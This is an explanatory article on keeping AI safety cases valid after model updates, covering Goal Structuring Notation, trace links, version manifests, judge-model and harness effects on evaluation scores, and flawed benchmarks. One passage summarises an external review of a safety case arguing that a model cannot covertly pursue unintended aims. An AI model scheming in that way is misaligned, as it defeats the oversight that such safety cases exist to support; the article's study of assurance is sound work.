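# Change impact analysis for safety arguments about updated AI systems

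## What a safety argument is and how an update can undermine it

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. The defense, aerospace, rail and car industries also use them. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to do the same, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

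Change impact analysis is done when somebody changes a system that already has a safety case. Arnold and Bohner's *Impact Analysis* (1993), which tried to clarify the term in software engineering, defines it as identifying what to modify to make a change, or what consequences the change might have. For a safety case, this means identifying which parts of the argument the change has undermined, which need checking again, and which still hold.

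Regulators once relied mainly on detailed safety codes, and operators claimed safety by following them. Kelly (2003) writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, new standards made operators produce and defend their own safety arguments. Whoever owns such an argument also has to keep it sound as the system changes.

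### The four parts of a safety case

Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* divides a safety case into requirements, argument, evidence and context. In an invented example, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about nonprescription medicines. The obvious danger is that it advises an overdose, and the requirement is that this risk be acceptably low. As evidence, testers asked the chatbot 3,000 dosing questions and found no answer above the maximum dose on the medicine's label.

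The argument is the reasoning that connects that result to the requirement. If the true error rate were one in a thousand, 3,000 independent questions would produce no errors only about 5 percent of the time, so the test gives fair grounds for believing that the rate is lower. This reasoning holds only if the test questions resemble those of real customers, and the pharmacy assumes that these customers are adults writing in English. Assumptions like these are part of the argument's context. Kelly remarks that nobody can argue safety without context, even for an ordinary house brick.

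He also found, in reviewing industrial safety cases, that authors tended to neglect the argument. They supplied hundreds of pages of analysis and left readers to guess how it related to the safety objectives. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, makes the reasoning explicit. The definitions below follow the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The pharmacy's argument now includes a filter, a separate program that checks each answer before the customer sees it.

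| Element | What it presents | In the pharmacy's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim | "The risk of overdose advice is acceptably low"; beneath it, "The model advises an overdose in fewer than one in 1,000 dosing questions" and "The filter blocks overdose advice" |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | The reasoning that joins a goal to the goals beneath it | Argue that the model rarely errs and that the filter catches the errors that remain |
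| Solution (circle) | A reference to an item of evidence | The report on the 3,000 questions; a report on 500 overdoses that testers planted to try the filter |
| Context | Information that fixes how to read a goal or strategy | Adult customers, writing in English, on the chain's website |
| Assumption (oval marked A) | A statement that the authors deliberately leave without support | The chatbot writes doses in milligrams |

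Two kinds of link join the elements. A "supported by" link, drawn as an arrow with a solid head, runs from a goal to the strategy, goals or solutions that support it. Older papers call this link "solved by". An "in the context of" link, drawn as an arrow with a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The links may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Context attached to a goal also applies to the goals beneath it, so the top goal's restriction to adults applies to every goal below.

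The GSN standard warns that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true. A diagram can still help with maintenance, because an engineer can follow its links when something changes, though only the links that someone has drawn. Kelly and McDermid observed that ordinary prose hides these dependencies and that authors often leave assumptions out.

### What an AI system consists of

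The pharmacy's customers never deal with a model alone. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns input text into output text. A working product adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, and often a retrieval system that fetches documents for the model to use. Some products also add long-term memory, tools such as a web browser, and a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it chooses. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that these parts shape behavior so strongly that nobody can assess safety properties apart from them.

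Safety cases do not always make clear which of these parts they cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, and they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, memory, tools and guardrails. This ambiguity makes it unclear whether adding a new tool counts as a change to the assured system.

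Training sets a model's weights. Pretraining adjusts them on an enormous body of text until the model is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as example answers or human ratings, to make the model follow instructions or adopt a manner. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and customers use one of these. A product can keep its name while its checkpoint changes. Lee and colleagues note that a company renting a model from a supplier may get no notice when that happens, which leaves the company with a safety case for a system it can no longer identify.

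### Failure without a visible fault

Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes its model to sound friendlier. The website stays up and no alarm sounds. The report on the 3,000 questions is still accurate, but it describes a checkpoint that the pharmacy no longer runs. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) call such evidence "stale" in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*. The simplest protection is to follow Kelly's advice and name the system's version in the safety case, so that a reader can see the mismatch.

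An update can make evidence stale without making the claim it supports false. Lee and colleagues write that fine-tuning, retraining, new data and wider access to tools "invalidate static evidence". That is slightly too strong as a statement about any one claim, because the friendlier model may be just as careful about doses as the old one. But the pharmacy has no reason to believe this until it tests again or argues that the old result carries over.

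The update does more damage to the claim that the filter blocks overdose advice, even though nobody has changed the filter. The filter looks for quantities in milligrams, but the friendlier model now writes "three tablets" instead. The claim is now false because it depended on the model giving doses in milligrams. If the testers ran the 500 planted overdoses through the filter again, it would still pass exactly as before, because the planted messages imitate the old model's style.

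Kelly and McDermid describe one such case from conventional engineering, the warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument depends, perhaps only implicitly, on drivers heeding the buzzer. If it sounds more often than it needs to, drivers can become conditioned to cancel it without thinking, which undermines the argument even though the equipment works perfectly.

A safety case can also go out of date if successor models improve faster than it assumed. The reviewers of the DeepMind case point to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document describing the model. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that concern it. If a model stays under a threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will not reach the dangerous level either. The reviewers object that some of these abilities, such as a model's awareness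 of its own situation, make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase them. They want the case to state what observed behavior would make it invalid. A safety margin is a legitimate reason to rely on old tests for a while, but the developer has to argue separately that the margin is large enough for how much a model can improve between tests.

### Revise, recheck or reuse

Kokaly and colleagues mark each element of a safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse after a change. Their example is a car's powered sliding door, which must open on request only at or below 15 kilometers per hour. If engineers rename the software function that opens the door, a claim that mentions the old name refers to something that no longer exists, so they must revise its wording. If they change how the door opens, the wording may still be right but the claim may no longer hold, so they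 must recheck it. They must also recheck any element they revise, and they can reuse any element that the change does not affect.

In the pharmacy example, the claim about the model's error rate needs rechecking after the fine-tuning. The test report needs revision because it names the old checkpoint and must eventually give results for the new one. The description of the customers can stay as it is.

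The change affects some of these elements directly and others only through the argument. The test report is about the model, so the change affects it directly. The error-rate claim depends on the report, and the top claim depends on the error-rate claim. Kelly and McDermid call this spread a "ripple effect". The impact set is everything the change may have affected, directly or indirectly. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) uses the term in the same way for documents that specify software.

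The impact set contains the parts of the argument that a change may have undermined. Rules that follow links find only this *potential* impact, which is why Kelly and McDermid call their own rules pessimistic. An engineer still has to examine each suspect part and decide whether the change undermined it. The *actual* impact is the portion that this examination confirms. The top claim about overdose risk becomes suspect as soon as the test report goes stale, but it may survive if the filter is strong enough to support it alone.

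### Missed impacts and false alarms

An analysis can leave out an element that the change affected, which is a missed impact, or flag one that it did not, which is a false alarm. *DRILS* (2026), which tests language models on tracing changes through software requirements, scores both. It measures effectiveness as the share of affected items that the analysis finds, and reviewer workload as the share of all items that the analysis flags, since a person has to look at each flagged item. It averages both measures over many changes.

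Suppose an update affects 20 of the 200 elements in a safety case. An analysis that flags 60 elements, including 18 of the affected ones, has an effectiveness of 0.9 (18 of 20) and a cost of 0.3 (60 of 200). It raises 42 false alarms and misses two affected elements. Flagging all 200 would raise both effectiveness and cost to 1, but the team would gain nothing over rebuilding the case from scratch.

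A false alarm creates unnecessary work. Kokaly and colleagues cite a study in which engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year assessing the impact of changes, and for an AI system one needless recheck can mean repeating a large evaluation or recalling outside experts. A missed impact creates no work at first. In ordinary software it often shows up soon, when a program fails to build or a test fails. Arnold and Bohner suggested that about 60 percent of analyses would underestimate the extent of a change, and they treated the consequence mainly as extra work. In a safety case, the missed element still appears valid, and people keep making decisions that rely on it. Kokaly and colleagues therefore insist that their method be *sound*, meaning that it misses nothing, even though this produces false alarms. An average score gives little reassurance here, because one of the two missed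 elements could be the assumption about milligrams.

The preference for false alarms has a limit. Arnold and Bohner point out that an estimate covering the whole system is of little help unless any change really does affect the whole system. This may be true of a retrained model.

### What the standards ask for

Regulators have long required safety cases to stay current with the systems they describe. Britain's railway regulations of 1994 required the author of a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate", and Kelly and McDermid complained that such rules gave little advice on how to do so. About two decades later Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed the published methods and found much the same gap. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and UL 4600, which covers autonomous products, both call for analysing the impact of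 a change and then updating the safety case to match. According to Cârlan and colleagues, neither standard offers a concrete technique, and safety engineers were still doing the work by hand.

Both standards have moved more toward management than toward method. Part 8 of ISO 26262 includes change management and configuration management (keeping track of which version of everything is in use) among its supporting processes. Cârlan and colleagues worked from the 2020 edition of UL 4600. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for self-driving vehicles. A pharmacy's chatbot is outside the scope of both standards.

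Safety case practice is less developed for general-purpose AI. Feakins and colleagues criticize the literature on safety cases for frontier models for concentrating on the decision to deploy, whereas in established practice the case lasts from the start of development until the system is retired. A case written for a single release is of little use to its owner when the system is next updated.

The owner therefore starts before any update by recording what each claim depends on and what the evidence depends on, including the programs and models that graded the tests. When an update comes, the team describes what changed, traces the effects through the argument by hand or with software, and revises the parts that no longer hold. Retraining makes this harder because it can change behavior unrelated to anything the team meant to change. The team then has to measure where the new model differs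 from the old one before it can decide which of the old evidence still applies.

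## Record what each claim depends on

The pharmacy's safety case mentions a model, a filter and a test report. When the pharmacy changes one of them, someone has to find every part of the argument that relied on the old version. Searching for the word "model" would return much of the document, but trace links make the relevant parts practical to find. A trace link is a recorded connection between an element of the argument and an artifact, which is anything the argument depends on that can have versions, such as a dataset or a settings file.

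Few safety cases have had good trace links. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains that GSN began as a way to draw arguments in paper documents, and that its diagrams referred to other documents by name. The paper cites a survey in which practitioners sometimes had no trace links when they assessed a change.

### What needs a version identifier

A hash is safer than a version number, which works only if people remember to update it. A program computes a hash, a short string, from a file's contents, and the hash changes if anyone alters the file. *SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) recommends hashes for both models and datasets. Its voluntary guidelines describe a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, an inventory of a system's components, their origins and their relationships.

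For a product like the pharmacy's, the trace record needs identifiers for at least these artifacts:

- Weights: the hash of the checkpoint, and any quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory).
- Training data: the hash and source of each dataset, and the steps that prepared it.
- System prompt: the full text, including any template that inserts details about the customer.
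- Decoding and reasoning settings: the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and the limits on how long the model may reason and answer.
- Tools: the version and permissions of each tool, and the description of it that the model reads.
- Filters: the rules or the classifier's weights, and the threshold for blocking an answer.
- Monitoring: what staff or software look for in live use, and what triggers an alert.
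- Usage policy: who may use the product, and for what.

No single published format covers all of this. The G7 guidelines describe models and datasets in detail and place filters under security controls, but do not mention the system prompt or the temperature. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds a field for the conditions a model runs under, including quantization and hardware. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) adds tool versions, retrieval sources and the configuration of evaluations.

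A company that rents its model cannot hash the weights because it never receives them. Under the G7 guidelines, the inventory's author marks the hash as unknown in that case. The best identifiers available are the supplier's name for the model and the date of each test, though neither would reveal if the supplier changed the checkpoint without announcing it.

Here is part of a trace record for the pharmacy, with invented version numbers:

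| Element | Artifact | Version | Changes to which the link is sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: overdose advice in fewer than one in 1,000 dosing questions | Weights | Checkpoint 14 | Any retraining or quantization |
| The same claim | System prompt | 7 | Any edit |
| The same claim | Decoding and reasoning settings | 3 | Temperature, reasoning limit, answer length |
| Evidence: report on the 3,000 questions | Question set | 2 | Questions added or removed; a new maximum dose on a label |
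| Claim: the filter blocks overdose advice | Filter | 5 | Changes to the rules about doses |
| Assumption: the chatbot writes doses in milligrams | Weights | Checkpoint 14 | Anything that alters how the model phrases a dose |
| Context: adult customers, writing in English | Usage policy | March 2026 | A new age group, language or website |

The row for the milligram assumption would have protected the pharmacy when it made its model friendlier. An engineer who looked up checkpoint 14 would have found that assumption and had a reason to check how the new model writes doses. The claim about the filter depends on the weights only indirectly, through that assumption.

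The last column limits false alarms. Koch proposes something similar for engineering work done by AI agents, where each item of evidence is recorded with the changes that would invalidate it, such as a change of tool, model, dataset, policy or hardware. In his example, a new compiler may invalidate tests of a device's built-in software but leave the approval of its requirements intact.

### Adding version numbers to the argument

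Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, showed how little information a program needs to find outdated evidence. Engineers add a version number to each goal or context element that refers to an artifact. They then annotate each solution, GSN's element for evidence, with four things:

- the version of the evidence
- an input manifest, which lists the artifacts that went into producing the evidence, with their versions
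- the phase of development in which the engineers obtained it
- the clause of the safety standard, if any, that requires it

A program can then check whether the argument cites two versions of the same evidence. It can also compare each manifest with the current versions of the artifacts it lists. The evidence is out of date if any listed version is older than the current one. When engineers know which artifact changed, the program can search for manifests that list an old version of it.

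These checks cover only direct inputs unless those inputs have manifests too. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate give the example of a life test that establishes how reliable a component is. The result is used in an analysis of how components fail, which is then used in an analysis of how those failures combine. If each step had a manifest, a program could trace the last analysis back to the life test. An AI evaluation depends on a similar chain, which includes the software that ran and graded the test.

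The main example is software that estimates how much fuel a heavy road vehicle has left. Running out of fuel is dangerous because the engine powers the steering and brakes. One claim is that the software's architecture is free from livelock, a condition in which parts of a program keep running but make no progress. The evidence comes from Uppaal, a model checker that explores the states a design can reach. The manifest lists version 1.5 of Uppaal and version 1.0 of the architecture.

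Suppose engineers simplify the architecture by removing the thread that estimates fuel and moving its work to the thread that handles fuel warnings. (A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside others.) The architecture is now at version 1.1. The program flags the livelock analysis and the broader claim that the architecture is free from common errors as out of date, because both carry the old version number. The broader claim may also refer to a thread that no longer exists.

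The authors acknowledge that tracking versions is an old idea. The programming tool *make* already uses it to decide which files to rebuild. The authors had not yet implemented their checks or studied how useful the checks were.

For AI systems, the program should check whether the evidence describes a different version from the live one, rather than an older one. If a team finds a problem with checkpoint 15 and goes back to checkpoint 14, evidence about checkpoint 15 no longer describes the live model. A check for older versions misses this because 15 is higher than 14. Such a check also can't compare hashes, which have no order.

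### Letting software inspect the artifacts

A difference in version shows only that something changed. Software can check whether the change matters by inspecting the artifact, if it can read both the argument and the artifact. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, an international standard, provides a common form for both. A metamodel defines which kinds of element a model may contain and how they may connect.

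ACCESS is a method for developing safety-critical systems around an assurance case, of which a safety case is one type. For each artifact, its software tool uses the standard metamodel to store the file's type, its location and a short query to run on it. A solution or context element in the argument cites that record. Wei and colleagues applied the method to an autonomous underwater vehicle. One claim is that the controller enters a high-caution mode when the vehicle might hit something. A query searches the controller's state diagram for the transitions that should make this happen. If an engineer deletes one of these transitions, the tool reports an error in the argument at the next evaluation.

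Another query calculates whether the power supply for a proximity sensor meets a reliability target. It reads a spreadsheet of component failure rates and computes

SPFM = 1 − (rate of safety-related failures that no mechanism catches) ÷ (total failure rate of safety-related parts).

The target for the single-point fault metric (SPFM) is a value above 0.9. In the excerpt that Wei and colleagues publish, 8.5 of the 129 failures per billion hours go uncaught, so the metric is about 0.93. If the protection on the microcontroller's memory caught 90 percent of faults instead of 99 percent, the uncaught rate would rise to 17.5, the metric would fall to 0.86, and the query would fail. After a smaller change to the spreadsheet, the metric would stay above the target and the query would still pass, but a version check would flag both changes.

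The pharmacy could write a similar query to confirm that its test report records no overdose advice. After retraining, the query would still pass because it would read the old report, so it also has to compare the checkpoint named in the report with the one customers are using.

Queries can contain mistakes too. The query that Wei and colleagues print for the state diagram retrieves transitions t4, t6 and t7, but their description of it lists t4, t5 and t6.

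Wei and colleagues also timed three engineers who each built safety cases for the same two subsystems. The engineer who worked by hand took 505 minutes on the first subsystem, the one with general modeling tools took 262, and the one with the ACCESS tool took 87. The times for the second subsystem were 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes. Because only one engineer used each method, the gaps may partly reflect differences between the engineers. The experiment also timed only building a safety case, not updating one. At the time, someone still had to start an evaluation to discover that a design change had invalidated part of the argument. Wei and colleagues left integration with version control for future work.

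Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues (2020), in *Checkable Safety Cases*, get more out of the links by giving claims types. Software cannot work out from a sentence of ordinary English that a claim is about one particular requirement. In their scheme, a "requirement satisfaction" claim must link to a requirement, and the strategy above it must link to the whole list of requirements. They illustrate this with a system that drives a car through city intersections:

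- The engineers delete a requirement to detect potholes and small objects. The claim about it now has a broken link.
- They decide to use cameras at short range and add a requirement for this. The software warns that no part of the argument covers it.
- They add a requirement that belongs to a different safety goal. The software reports that it cannot support this branch of the argument.
- They change "medium range zone" to "long range zone" in a requirement. The software marks the old verification result as outdated, because the two zones need different sensing capabilities.

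The check for additions is especially useful for AI systems. Suppose the pharmacy gives its chatbot a tool that looks up a customer's past purchases. No existing manifest mentions this tool, so comparing versions would miss it. A completeness check would compare the list of tools with the argument and report any tool that no claim covers. The pharmacy can run this check only if its argument contains a strategy that goes through the tools one by one.

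These methods need more structure than most projects have. Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues note that engineers often keep safety documents as plain text, spread across programs that may have no open interface. Some researchers have extended the approach to machine learning. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) traces changes in a pedestrian detector's inputs to its datasets and performance requirements. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) expresses each piece of evidence for an emergency braking system as a measurement or logical formula, so that a query can highlight evidence that is no longer valid. The detector and the braking system each have a narrow job, and the range of inputs would be much harder to specify for a chatbot that accepts any text.

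### How detailed the links should be

The pharmacy could link its claim about overdose advice to the whole filter, or only to the filter's rules about doses. If it links the claim to the whole filter, a new rule against swearing would flag the claim unnecessarily. Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues criticize the method of Kokaly and colleagues for this problem, because it marks a claim for revision after any change to the design element that the claim refers to. Their own checks flag a claim only after changes that matter for that type of claim, and they suggest using the earlier method for changes that no check covers.

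Fine links take longer to record, and they break when someone renames or splits an item. They can also hide an impact if the parts of an artifact interact. The pharmacy might link its error-rate claim only to the system prompt's paragraph about doses, but a new sentence about warmth elsewhere in the prompt could change how the model answers a dosing question, because the model processes the whole prompt. Fine links suit parts that work independently, such as separate filter rules or tool permissions. A link to the whole artifact is safer for prompts, training data and weights.

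There is no settled standard for how finely to divide an AI system. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) list the right level of detail for training subsets, checkpoints and changing configurations as an open problem.

### Which links software can generate

People are slow to draw links and often forget to update them. Software can help if the links contain enough information for a program to find and load whatever is at each end. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calls such links "executable".

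AI bills of materials are one source of such links. Safronov and colleagues' format, TAIBOM, connects each set of weights to the training data, code and configuration that produced it, and adds digital signatures that expose tampering. If someone discovers a vulnerability in a training library, engineers can use the records to find the models trained with it. Safronov and colleagues found that SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used inventory formats, can list the components but do not capture how one produced another.

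Radanliev and colleagues automated the collection of these records. Their software inspects a job before, during and after it runs, and in a trial with a model that predicts cancer outcomes, it reduced manual oversight by 63 percent. They also warn that existing tools for generating software inventories often give different results for the same input. Generated records therefore need checking too. Koch's format labels each entry as declared, inferred, verified or unresolved, so an engineer can see which entries to check first.

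All these links connect one artifact to another. An inventory can show which data went into a checkpoint, but it contains nothing about overdoses or milligrams. Koch points out that listing components does not prove that a system meets a requirement, and proposes linking changes in the inventory to the claims they affect. He has tested the rules of his framework in software but has not shown that it works in production.

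For now, it makes sense to generate the links between artifacts automatically and have people draw the links from claims. People can start from a hazard analysis, which works out how a system could cause harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) derives each claim in a safety case from an element of such an analysis. When the analysis changes, engineers can find the claims that came from the changed part.

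### How trace records fail

A missing link is dangerous because the lookup returns nothing, which looks the same as finding no impact. Automated analysis offers little protection against this. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes two methods, but both rely on existing links, and one also needs an engineer to remove false alarms by hand. Koch proposes recording whether the list of dependencies is complete. His rules permit reuse of evidence only when the list is complete and everything on it is unchanged. For higher-risk work, an incomplete list means more evidence needs rechecking.

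Links also go stale. Suppose an engineer fixes an urgent problem by editing the live system prompt, but the trace record still lists version 7. Every check against the record will pass even though the prompt has changed. To prevent this, a program should take identifiers from the running product. Koch also requires a final comparison immediately before deployment, so that the version a reviewer approved is the one that goes live. The record also needs updating when there are new test results. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) includes this step in its procedure by having engineers raise the version tag on the element that cites a piece of evidence when they replace that evidence.

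An implicit assumption isn't an element of the argument, so it can't be linked to anything. Templates can prompt writers to record their assumptions. Cârlan and Gallina (2020), in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis*, designed templates that refer to every artifact from the safety process and have writers identify which properties of the operating context are likely to change. They tried the templates on a simplified airbag system. Templates like these work for changes that writers can foresee, but few people would think to record that a chatbot uses milligrams.

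Monitoring can test a stated assumption directly. In a simulation of the underwater vehicle, Wei and colleagues' software checked every 50 milliseconds that obstacle readings were within their expected range. The pharmacy could count answers that give a dose without using milligrams. A sudden rise would reveal the problem even if nobody had connected the assumption to the latest update.

Even a complete and current record leaves the hardest problem unsolved. Every claim about the chatbot's behavior depends on the same weights, and the pharmacy has no separate file of "dosing weights" to link its dosing claims to. Any retraining therefore flags all these claims. Engineers cannot simply dismiss most of the flags because, as *Transfer Assurance* explains, even a small change in the training data may affect a model in unpredictable ways. Under current practice, the retrained model would need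 a full assessment and a new safety case.

Trace links are still useful for updates that don't change the weights, such as a new filter rule or a wider usage policy. They also identify parts of the argument that don't depend on the weights, such as the description of the customers. But after the friendlier fine-tuning, a lookup would return both the error-rate claim and the milligram assumption, without indicating that the assumption was the one that had become false.

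## Find what the evidence itself depends on

The pharmacy's trace record links the report on the 3,000 dosing questions to a checkpoint and a question set. The finding of no overdoses also depends on the software that ran the questions and on whoever graded the answers. If either changes, the score can change even if the model stays the same.

### What goes into a score

Suppose the pharmacy has a second language model, called a judge model, grade the 3,000 answers. The result then depends on eight things:

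| Part | In the pharmacy's test | How a change can alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint 14 | Retraining may make overdoses more or less common |
| Prompts | The system prompt and the wording of each question | A blunt question may draw out a dose where a vague one would not |
| Dataset | The questions and the maximum dose for each medicine | A wrong maximum in the answer key can hide an overdose |
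| Evaluation harness | The software that sends questions, runs any tools and records answers | If it cuts answers short, it may lose the sentence with the dose |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and attempts per question | More attempts give a rare overdose more chances to appear |
| Judge model | The model that grades the answers | A weaker judge misses more overdoses |
| Grading instructions | The text that tells the judge what counts as an overdose | A limit per day and a limit per dose give different counts |
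| Human baseline | How often pharmacists get the same questions wrong | More experienced pharmacists make the chatbot look worse |

### The judge and its instructions

If a model breaks a rule in 4 percent of its answers, a judge that catches 90 percent of violations and raises no false alarms will give a measured rate of 3.6 percent. If the developer replaces that judge with one that catches 75 percent, also without false alarms, the measured rate falls to 3.0 percent. The developer could then announce that violations had fallen by a sixth, although the model had not changed.

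Real judges do raise false alarms, so the full formula is

reported rate = true rate × share of violations caught + (1 − true rate) × share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged.

If the replacement judge also flagged 1 percent of acceptable answers, the measured rate would be 3.96 percent. This is almost exactly the true rate, but only because the acceptable answers it flagged would nearly offset the unacceptable ones it missed. About a quarter of the answers it flagged would be acceptable.

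A weak judge also makes a clean result less convincing. If the judge catches 75 percent of overdoses, a chatbot with an error rate of one in a thousand has about a 10 percent chance of passing the 3,000-question test, up from about 5 percent.

A judge model's instructions can change the results even when the model stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge rated 13.3 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful under one version and 37.5 percent under another. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from the wording of the instructions rather than the grading procedure they described. Zhang had no human labels for comparison,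 so the experiment cannot show which version was right.

Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a test of resistance to misuse in which the measured success rate of attacks was 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64 and 36 percent.

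A judge can also become less accurate because the model it grades has changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance as the models, attacks and topics varied. That sample is harder than ordinary traffic, because people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Zhang cites a separate study in which small changes of style raised judges' miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. The pharmacy made its model friendlier, so an unchanged judge might now miss overdoses that it would have caught in the old model's plainer answers.

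### The harness, the settings and chance

The harness has more influence when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), on a set of coding tasks called SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

Even the server can affect a score, because an agent may run out of time or memory. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, the server settings with the most and least resources produced scores 6 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another agent benchmark. Terminal-Bench's developers used the same method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They also repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy, so scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 are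 not comparable.

These effects vary from test to test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.15 on one benchmark and 0.85 on another, where 1 is full agreement. Safety test results may vary less than capability test results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a large study by Gringras that tested six leading models and found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

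A developer who sells the model with a scaffold should treat the scaffold as part of the product. Changing the scaffold is then an update to the system, and a resulting change in score may reflect a real difference for customers. If the scaffold is used only for testing, the change in score may not reflect any difference for customers.

Chance complicates all these comparisons. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400. But repeating a run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score half as much, from 0.733 to 0.867. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs and found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting that should remove chance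 from the choice of tokens. A team that runs each version once therefore cannot tell whether a three-point difference came from the update or from chance.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A benchmark can stop being useful without anyone editing it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 coding problems from open-source projects. In each problem, a model has to fix a reported fault, and software tests check the repair. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after three engineers reviewed each problem, and it became a standard measure of progress.

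The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives the reasons. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned.

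Those flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark (about 82 problems), more than the 5 to 10 percent error rate Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure improvement.

The other fault inflated scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and every model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, it referred in its written reasoning to a parameter that was not mentioned in the problem but was included in a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because they increasingly reflected what a model had seen in training.

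If a test dataset turns out to be flawed, version checks won't reveal the problem in a safety case that cites a score from it, because the dataset's hash is still the same. Someone has to mark the dataset as suspect and look up the evidence that relies on it. Retraining can also invalidate a test that was sound for the previous model, if the new training data includes the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others were so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. A developer using the benchmark could therefore understate or overstate a model's ability, depending on which faults affected the model's score more.

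Scores reported for "SWE-bench Verified" have come from different sets of problems and different test setups. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems, while developers have reported scores on 477, 489 and all 500. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and token limits in February 2026, and key models scored significantly higher when it retested them.

### Why developers restate old scores

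Some developers now warn readers not to compare scores across reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a system card, the document in which the company reports its tests of a model. It includes new scores for some earlier models, but OpenAI cautions that scores from previous cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders, datasets, evaluations and other measurement details change over time. Many of the tests count violations of OpenAI's policies, so the same answer may pass under one policy and fail under the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* contains a similar warning, after the company refined its automated graders and updated its questions.

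The human baseline can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) compared models on a virology test with an expert baseline of 22.1 percent. The August card uses 31 percent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. A model that scored 25 percent would be above the May baseline but below the August one.

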